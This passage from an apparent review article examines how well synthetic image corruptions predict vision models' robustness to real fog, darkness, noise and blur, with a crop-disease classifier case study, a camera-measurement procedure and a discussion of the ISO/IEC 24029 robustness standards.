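| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to the real condition it predicts. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter.

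These correlations are also quite uncertain. The study lists 26 combinations of model design and backbone for Cityscapes. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation of 0.759, and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Many share components, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Agnihotri and colleagues also correlate raw scores without adjusting for performance on clean Cityscapes images. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from better models doing better on both tests, an effect that effective robustness was designed to remove.

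*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to make a stronger claim, that synthetic corruptions make it unnecessary to collect such images in the wild. That claim is too strong, because although an overall correlation of 0.76 may be enough to choose a few promising models, a car maker who skipped night-time photographs would be relying on a correlation of 0.27.

No published study seems to have repeated these comparisons with the leading multimodal models of late 2026. Those models were trained on far more varied photographs, so correlations measured on older networks may not apply to them.

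### A crop-disease classifier

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) shows what a developer can learn from synthetic corruptions before any field test. The paper describes a small network designed to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd on cheap phones. The researchers trained it on smartphone pictures taken in Bangladesh under controlled light and against a uniform background. It classified 99.52% of the test pictures correctly.

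They then applied five corruptions at five severities. Accuracy on uncorrupted images was 99.57%. Compression and blur reduced it least, by an average of 7.7 and 9.2 points. With additive noise, accuracy was 97.1% at severity 2, 67.3% at severity 3 and 20.2% at severity 5. Guessing among the 12 classes would give about 8%. Brightening reduced accuracy more than noise on average, by 43.2 points, and even the mildest level lowered it to 90.2%.

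Mandal and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way they made the pictures. The phones stored them as JPEGs, so the network had trained on compressed images, but because the lighting was controlled, the pictures had no strong noise or large changes in exposure. The training pictures don't explain the network's tolerance of blur, because the team had removed blurred and badly focused pictures from the dataset. They suggest that moderate blur leaves the texture of diseased spots intact.

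The weakness to brightness is the most useful finding, since farmers will take pictures in both direct sun and shade. The developers therefore have reason to add brightness changes to the training data and to test in the field at different times of day. But the severity levels have no known relation to the light in a field or the noise of a particular phone, so they can't be used to predict how often the app will be wrong. Mandal and colleagues have not yet tested the app in the field and describe the corruption tests as a proxy.

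### Finding a gross weakness

The probes are easiest to justify when the goal is to find a large, unexpected drop in performance. The artificial corruption doesn't have to match real corruption exactly, and a false alarm only means running a follow-up test. AgroVisNet's result under brighter light is a good example.

Zhang and colleagues tested concept-based classifiers on a dataset of 200 bird species. The classifiers were right on 75–78% of clean pictures but only 3–8% of pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise. Anyone planning to use such a classifier with a cheap camera at dusk should check it on photographs from that camera.

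How much a weakness matters depends on the strength of corruption at which it appears. A small loss of accuracy at a common noise level may matter more than a collapse at a level the camera never produces. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a classifier can pass the Gaussian blur test and still fail on photographs taken with an astigmatic lens, or pass the contrast test and fail on a photograph of a person in front of a window.

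### Comparing models for a known camera

Probes can also help choose between classifiers, but the evidence is mixed. Synthetic blur ranked networks well on real blurry photographs, but synthetic fog ranked segmentation models poorly in real fog. Among the ResNet-50s that Baek and colleagues fine-tuned without camera images, the one that did best on ImageNet-C did worst on ImageNet-ES. If the camera is known, the tester can measure its faults instead of relying on a general benchmark:

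1. Photograph a plain grey card at several brightness levels and ISO settings, and measure how the noise changes with brightness.
2. Photograph a test chart to measure the blur at the centre, the edges and the corners of the frame.
3. Add the measured noise to raw sensor data, before the camera's colour processing, denoising and compression.
4. Compare the classifiers at the strengths that the camera actually produces.
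5. Check the ranking on real photographs from the same camera.

The last step does not require a large set of photographs. Suppose that exactly one of two classifiers is right on 15% of the photographs. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about √(0.15/n) for n photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 1.2 points, so a true difference of 5 points would be clear. With 200, it is 2.7 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

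### Certifying fitness for deployment

None of this evidence supports using a probe's threshold as proof that a classifier is fit for use. Even where a synthetic test ranks models correctly, it doesn't give their error rates on real photographs. A classifier with a low average error can also fail in rare conditions, such as snow at night, that no single-corruption probe covers. Certification therefore requires photographs from the intended camera and conditions, with enough examples of each dangerous condition to estimate a separate error rate for it.

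The main international standards on neural network robustness, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, allow probes but do not endorse a particular threshold. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove that a network behaves as required over a defined set of inputs. The proofs for blur and contrast described earlier are of this kind.

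Neither part sets a level of noise, blur or contrast reduction that every classifier must withstand. The developer has to choose the property and the range of inputs and justify both for the intended use. A proof that no blur up to some width changes the label is stronger evidence than a line search that found no change, but it covers only the blur described by its formula. The developer also has to use measurements to check whether that formula describes the lens.
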